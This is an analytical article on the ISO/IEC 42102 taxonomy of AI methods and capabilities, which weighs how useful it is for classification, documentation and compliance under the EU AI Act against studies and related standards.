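The three agents could even run on the same model. An assessor could not tell them apart by their methods and capabilities. Only the criticality axis would separate them, because a mistake in a patient's record can do far more harm than a clumsy reply to a customer. The grid works best for specialised products, which were the norm in 2021, and becomes less informative as a single system can perform more tasks.

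The 2026 draft improves the description. It now gives self-supervised learning its own heading and has two tables on how machine learning models train and what kinds of output they produce. An assessor can use multimodality to separate a text-only model from one that also reads images, and generative behaviour to separate both from a system that only sorts data into categories. Planning and decision making could distinguish an agent from a simple chatbot.

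These descriptors are much less useful for comparing agents, because most modern agents plan, make decisions and generate text. Adding more descriptors helps only if they apply to some agents and not others.

The annex tables may help more. DIN lists one table for use cases of advanced AI systems and another for advanced machine learning models. A single model can be part of many products, so with separate tables a developer could describe the model once, and each provider could describe what its own product adds, such as access to a hospital database. Breaking the product into components would help for the same reason.

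In October 2024, SC 42 also opened a preliminary project for a taxonomy of methods specific to natural language processing. Its purposes included possibly extending ISO/IEC 42102 and clarifying the boundary between tasks and methods. The project could help assessors distinguish language systems that work differently, but not two agents that use the same model for different jobs.

To distinguish those agents, an assessor would need to know which tools each one can use and what it may do without human approval. An agent that suggests a change to a patient's record poses a different risk from one that makes the change itself. The roadmap's separate classification by autonomy would have captured this difference. But the 2021 article made autonomy part of criticality, and the 2026 draft has neither a clause on criticality nor a heading for autonomy.

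## What the classification can do under the EU AI Act and how it has been received

In the 2022 slides for JTC 21, Holoyad named four parts of the draft AI Act that a common classification could support: the list of AI techniques in Annex I, technical documentation (Article 11), transparency (Article 13) and the EU database of high-risk systems (then Article 60). He also suggested the classification as a basis for conformity assessment and market surveillance.

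The later proposal for a European version of ISO/IEC 42102, which BSI posted for comment, described further uses. Developers could use the categories to structure a system's logs and to label products. Authorities could use them to keep track of AI systems recalled from the European market. Certification schemes could specify the tests and assessor skills needed for each pair of method and capability.

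### The definition of AI

Annex I of the draft Act listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and a mixed group of statistical, search and optimisation methods. These correspond roughly to three of the grid's four method families, so placing software on the method axis would have been strong evidence that it was AI in the legal sense.

The final Act has no such list. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Annex I now lists EU product laws, such as those on lifts, toys and medical devices.

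In doubtful cases, a good description of a product's method can still help a provider decide whether the Act applies. The Act's recitals list machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that enable inference, and exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. But the grid includes rule-based approaches, so a product can have a place on its method axis without being an AI system under the Act.

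### One system with two purposes

An AI system can be high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside assessment. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

Suppose a program uses a language model to rank documents by how well they match a description. A marketing team uses it to find customer letters about a complaint, and a personnel department uses it to shortlist job applicants. In the grid, both uses have the same method, machine learning, and the same capability, processing and understanding. Under the Act, the recruitment use is normally high-risk, while the marketing use usually has no special duties.

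The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Wer nicht wagt, der nicht gewinnt?* gives a similar example from industry. Software that predicts when equipment needs maintenance may carry minimal risk in a factory but be high-risk in a wind turbine, which is critical infrastructure. Risk can also depend on the data. Shift-planning software may be harmless if it uses expected customer numbers, but can easily become high-risk if it uses individual employees' characteristics.

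The 2026 amendments gave purpose an even larger role. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that only assists users or optimises performance does not qualify. However, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a component still counts if its failure would endanger people.

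From 2 December 2026, the same regulation bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to make such material, and systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly make it and lack adequate safeguards. It does not cover image generators merely because they are technically able to make it. One product could therefore be legal and another banned even if both have the same methods and capabilities in the grid.

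### When capabilities do affect the legal category

The appliedAI study tried to sort real products by the Act's risk classes, using 2,451 use cases from the websites and product materials of 628 German AI start-ups. A language model classified each use case, human experts reviewed the results, and each start-up received the class of its riskiest use case.

| Class | Start-ups | Share of those classified |
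|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 0 | 0% |
| High-risk | 142 | 25.4% |
| Transparency duties | 147 | 26.3% |
| Minimal or no risk | 270 | 48.3% |
| Unclear | 69 | Excluded |

The appliedAI Institute for Europe contrasts the high-risk share with the European Commission's 2021 estimate that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The two figures measure different things, because the Commission estimated a share of applications, while the study counted companies by their riskiest application, and the average start-up had about four applications. The reviewers also did not consider the exemptions in Article 6(3), which can take a system with a listed use out of the high-risk class. The study is better evidence of how many start-ups may face the strict rules than of how many products will.

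The 69 unclear cases are more informative about the value of a common classification. The study describes three of them. The reviewers did not know where customers would use a battery analysis platform, and a description of its methods and capabilities would not have shown this. They also could not tell whether an agent that scans the news wrote new content or only found existing articles, or whether a system that tracks people's movements on video could also identify them.

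The last two questions are about capabilities. The 2026 draft of ISO/IEC 42102 has a heading for generative behaviour, so a provider who used it could have shown whether the news agent writes text. Whether a system identifies people is harder to show, because a broad term such as "image understanding" covers both following a moving body and recognising a face.

Capabilities matter most for the Act's transparency duties, under which providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and mark synthetic content. Of the 111 generative AI start-ups in the study, 59% had transparency duties without being high-risk, and about 13% were high-risk. The Act also imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", but these depend on how powerful a model is, which the grid does not measure.

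An earlier study, appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), classified more than 100 systems under the draft Act and found 18% high-risk, 42% low-risk and 40% unclear. In the later study, only 11% were unclear. Clearer legislation is only one possible reason for the drop, because the law, the products and the procedure had all changed.

### The five criticality levels beside the Act

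The grid's criticality axis can separate the recruitment program from the marketing one, but its levels do not translate directly into the Act's categories. The table shows how the Act treats examples from the 2021 article.

| Level | Example | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purchase recommendations | Usually no special duties |
| 2 | Automatic settlement of claims | Usually no special duties; the listed insurance uses are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover |
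| 3 | Automated credit allocation | High-risk if it assesses the creditworthiness of individuals |
| 4 | AI-based medical diagnostics | High-risk if medical device law requires an outside assessment |
| 4 | Autonomous driving | High-risk in principle, but vehicle law sets the requirements |
| 5 | Real-time biometric identification in public | Banned for law enforcement, with exceptions |
| 5 | Autonomous weapons | Outside the Act, which exempts military systems |

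The pyramid and the Act have a similar order but different steps. The pyramid has separate controls for levels 3 and 4, while the Act has a single high-risk category. A high-risk system can also have transparency duties under the Act, so these duties are not a lower step.

A company that relied on the grid could therefore prepare for the wrong rules. The 2021 article placed evaluating a dented-fender claim at level 3, where an insurer might need approval before using the software, but the AI Act requires no such approval for ordinary car insurance claims. A carmaker that placed a self-driving system at level 4 would still have to look up the vehicle legislation to learn what it must do.

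### Documentation, logs, labels and tests

Articles 11 and 13 are still in the Act and fit the classification better. Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to document the system's general logic, algorithms and main design choices. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must explain the system's purpose, capabilities and limits, including its accuracy.

Standard terms would make these documents easier to compare but would supply only a small part of their content. The terms "convolutional neural network" and "image understanding" correctly describe a traffic sign recogniser, but a carmaker cannot learn from them how often the system misreads signs in fog. The table of contents of DIN's *Taxonomie der Methoden und Fähigkeiten von KI-Systemen* (2026), the German edition of the draft ISO/IEC 42102, has no heading for a system's limitations.

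The classification could be more useful for the EU database, now in Article 71. Providers must enter a system's intended purpose and a short description of its operating logic, but the Act does not prescribe a vocabulary for methods. If an authority found a flaw in one kind of neural network, standard terms would let it search for other registered products that use the same kind. With free text, it might have to read the entries one by one. Standard terms would also make an overview of recalled systems searchable in this way.

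The classification could plausibly be used in logs too. The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and in a system with several components, an investigator needs to know which one caused an error. If an insurer paid too much for a damaged car, the investigator could use a well-structured log to find out whether the image recognition overestimated the damage or the payment software applied the wrong rule. The standard on logging would still have to specify which events to record and in what detail.

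Labels have the weakest legal basis, because the Act does not require products to carry a label listing their methods and capabilities. It does require a CE mark for high-risk systems and a marking for some AI-generated content. Companies could add a label voluntarily. Buyers might find it useful, but they could also mistake it for a sign that someone had checked the product's safety.

Matching tests and skills to methods and capabilities would help assessors most. An expert in image recognition may know little about software that applies insurance rules, and the Act requires outside assessment bodies to have staff who know the relevant types of AI system. Holoyad's 2023 slides also listed auditors' competence as a gap. But this matching is only a suggestion in the proposal, and the 2026 draft has no table that assigns tests or skills to methods and capabilities.

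### Whether following ISO/IEC 42102 would prove compliance

Following ISO/IEC 42102 will probably not give a provider a presumption of conformity, which depends on a citation in the Official Journal. The European proposal said only that the standard could meet part of the Commission's request on transparency, such as instructions on a system's capabilities and limitations.

The draft also seems to lack the annex that maps a harmonised standard's clauses to the Act. The German edition has four informative annexes, and none of their titles suggests such a map. JTC 21 could still add one. The project page for DIN's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, a planned guide to the harmonised standards, expressly rules out a presumption of conformity. By contrast, ISO's catalogue page for the draft, *Framework for characterizing AI system methods and capabilities*, neither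 confirms nor rules one out.

Without a citation, a provider could use ISO/IEC 42102 to write clearer documents, but would have to show in another way that those documents met the law. JTC 21 is drafting a separate European standard on transparency for this purpose.

The Act's main duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. One reason given in the regulation for the change is the late arrival of standards.

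SC 42 aims to publish ISO/IEC 42102 on 30 April 2027, before both dates. But the standard may take time to affect existing products. Orrick explains that systems with Annex III uses that are already on the market before the December 2027 date come under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

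### Overlap with the transparency standard

The European proposal justified ISO/IEC 42102 partly by claiming that there was "basically no standard" for specifying the capabilities of AI systems. That claim is now too strong. CEN-CENELEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), the European edition of ISO/IEC 12792, has a clause on capabilities and others on intended purposes, functional limitations, recommended uses and uses to avoid. It also covers the type of technology and the algorithm of the model inside a system.

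ISO/IEC 12792 lists the information that people may need about an AI system, while ISO/IEC 42102 offers terms for describing two parts of that information, capabilities and methods, in detail. In ISO/IEC 12792, the clauses on purposes, capabilities, limitations, recommended uses and uses to avoid all begin on the same page. The draft of ISO/IEC 42102 has about nine pages on capabilities alone and about ten on methods.

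The proposal was therefore right that a detailed vocabulary was missing. A provider could use ISO/IEC 12792 as the outline of a transparency document and take the entries for methods and capabilities from ISO/IEC 42102. The draft's clause on use with other standards would be a sensible place to explain this. For the recruitment program, ISO/IEC 12792 would prompt the provider to state that the program ranks job applicants and to name uses to avoid. With ISO/IEC 42102, the provider would also describe how the program processes text.

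ISO/IEC 12792 covers more of what the Act requires in the instructions for use than the classification does, because the standard includes purpose and limitations. A small company with time for only one of the two would probably gain more from ISO/IEC 12792.

### Who has taken up the scheme

Schmid and colleagues designed the grid as a "core tool" for managing AI standards and compliance. Most of its visible uptake has been in standards committees, from the German committee to SC 42. BSI, the British standards body, also issued the draft for comment in June 2026 under a European standard number, as *Framework for characterizing AI system methods and capabilities* (2026).

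This is a considerable achievement for a scheme that began with a small group of authors. Experts from several countries evidently thought the subject worth a standard. But committees can negotiate a text without testing it on users, so two assessors might still describe the same product differently. Holoyad served as editor, so the committee work is not an independent endorsement.

There is little sign that anyone outside the committees uses the grid. No regulator or company appears to have published a classification of its own products using it, and no one seems to have tested it independently. Detailed criticism is also scarce. Bitkom's objections to the criticality pyramid apply to the grid, but they predate it and concerned the Data Ethics Commission's work.

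The Bundesnetzagentur, Holoyad's own agency, also explains the AI Act without the grid. Its 2025 presentation for businesses, *Die Risikoklassifizierung nach der KI-Verordnung*, uses the Act's four risk levels and sorts high-risk systems by product law, area and use. The agency's online tool takes users through the legal definition of AI, the bans, the high-risk rules and the transparency duties in under 15 minutes. This is the right approach for companies that want to know their legal duties, and they have little reason to learn a second scheme first.

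Some general criticism of AI classifications applies to the grid. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (2024) argues that a classification for AI governance should be fit for its purpose, simple and clear, and stable over time. The grid is reasonably fit for choosing tests but poorly suited to deciding legal status. Its overlapping categories make it less clear, and the 2026 draft makes it less stable by adding a large group of emergent behaviours and dropping criticality.

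### Evidence from other classification schemes

*Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021), which reports an experiment at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), provides the closest evidence on whether people can use such a scheme. The experiment tested four other frameworks with 361 people in the United States, who read short descriptions of real AI systems, including a missile defence system, a credit scoring system and the Go program AlphaGo Zero, and made 1,831 classifications.

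Frameworks A, B and C classified systems only by their autonomy and impact. Framework D, based on work at the OECD, had nine categories, including the sector, the data, the tasks and how the model acquired its capabilities. Aiken counted a classification as consistent if at least 65% of users chose the same answer, and as accurate if at least 65% chose the experts' answer.

The better frameworks produced consistent and accurate classifications more than twice as often as the worst one. Framework C's rate was 44%. Its three levels of autonomy had descriptive names, "action", "decision" and "perception", instead of degrees such as "high" and "low". People did better with Framework A when they had a rubric, a one-page summary of the categories. Without the rubric, the average Framework A user matched the experts on only 43% of answers, compared with 60% for Framework C, which came with a rubric.

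The results for Framework D are the most relevant to the grid. Users were best at recognising tasks, such as forecasting or detecting events, which resemble the grid's capabilities. For six of the seven systems, a majority of users correctly identified at least one task. Users were much worse at saying whether a model had acquired its capabilities from expert knowledge, from data, or from data and experience, which is close to the grid's method axis. Only AlphaGo Zero met the 65% threshold on this question. For most of the other systems, 50% to 60% of users answered correctly.

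This suggests that buyers and the public could use a description of capabilities more easily than one of methods. It also supports giving users a short guide, and the 2026 draft contains step-by-step instructions. But Aiken found that technical characteristics require more information than is usually available about a system. A provider has that information, and a trained assessor can ask for it, so both should do better than people who had read only a short public description.

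The experiment does not show how large the improvement was. The experts disagreed about some classifications, so Aiken treated accuracy as a weaker measure than consistency. CSET also sent the survey to a small sample of US government officials, but only 11 responded, too few for Aiken to report their results.
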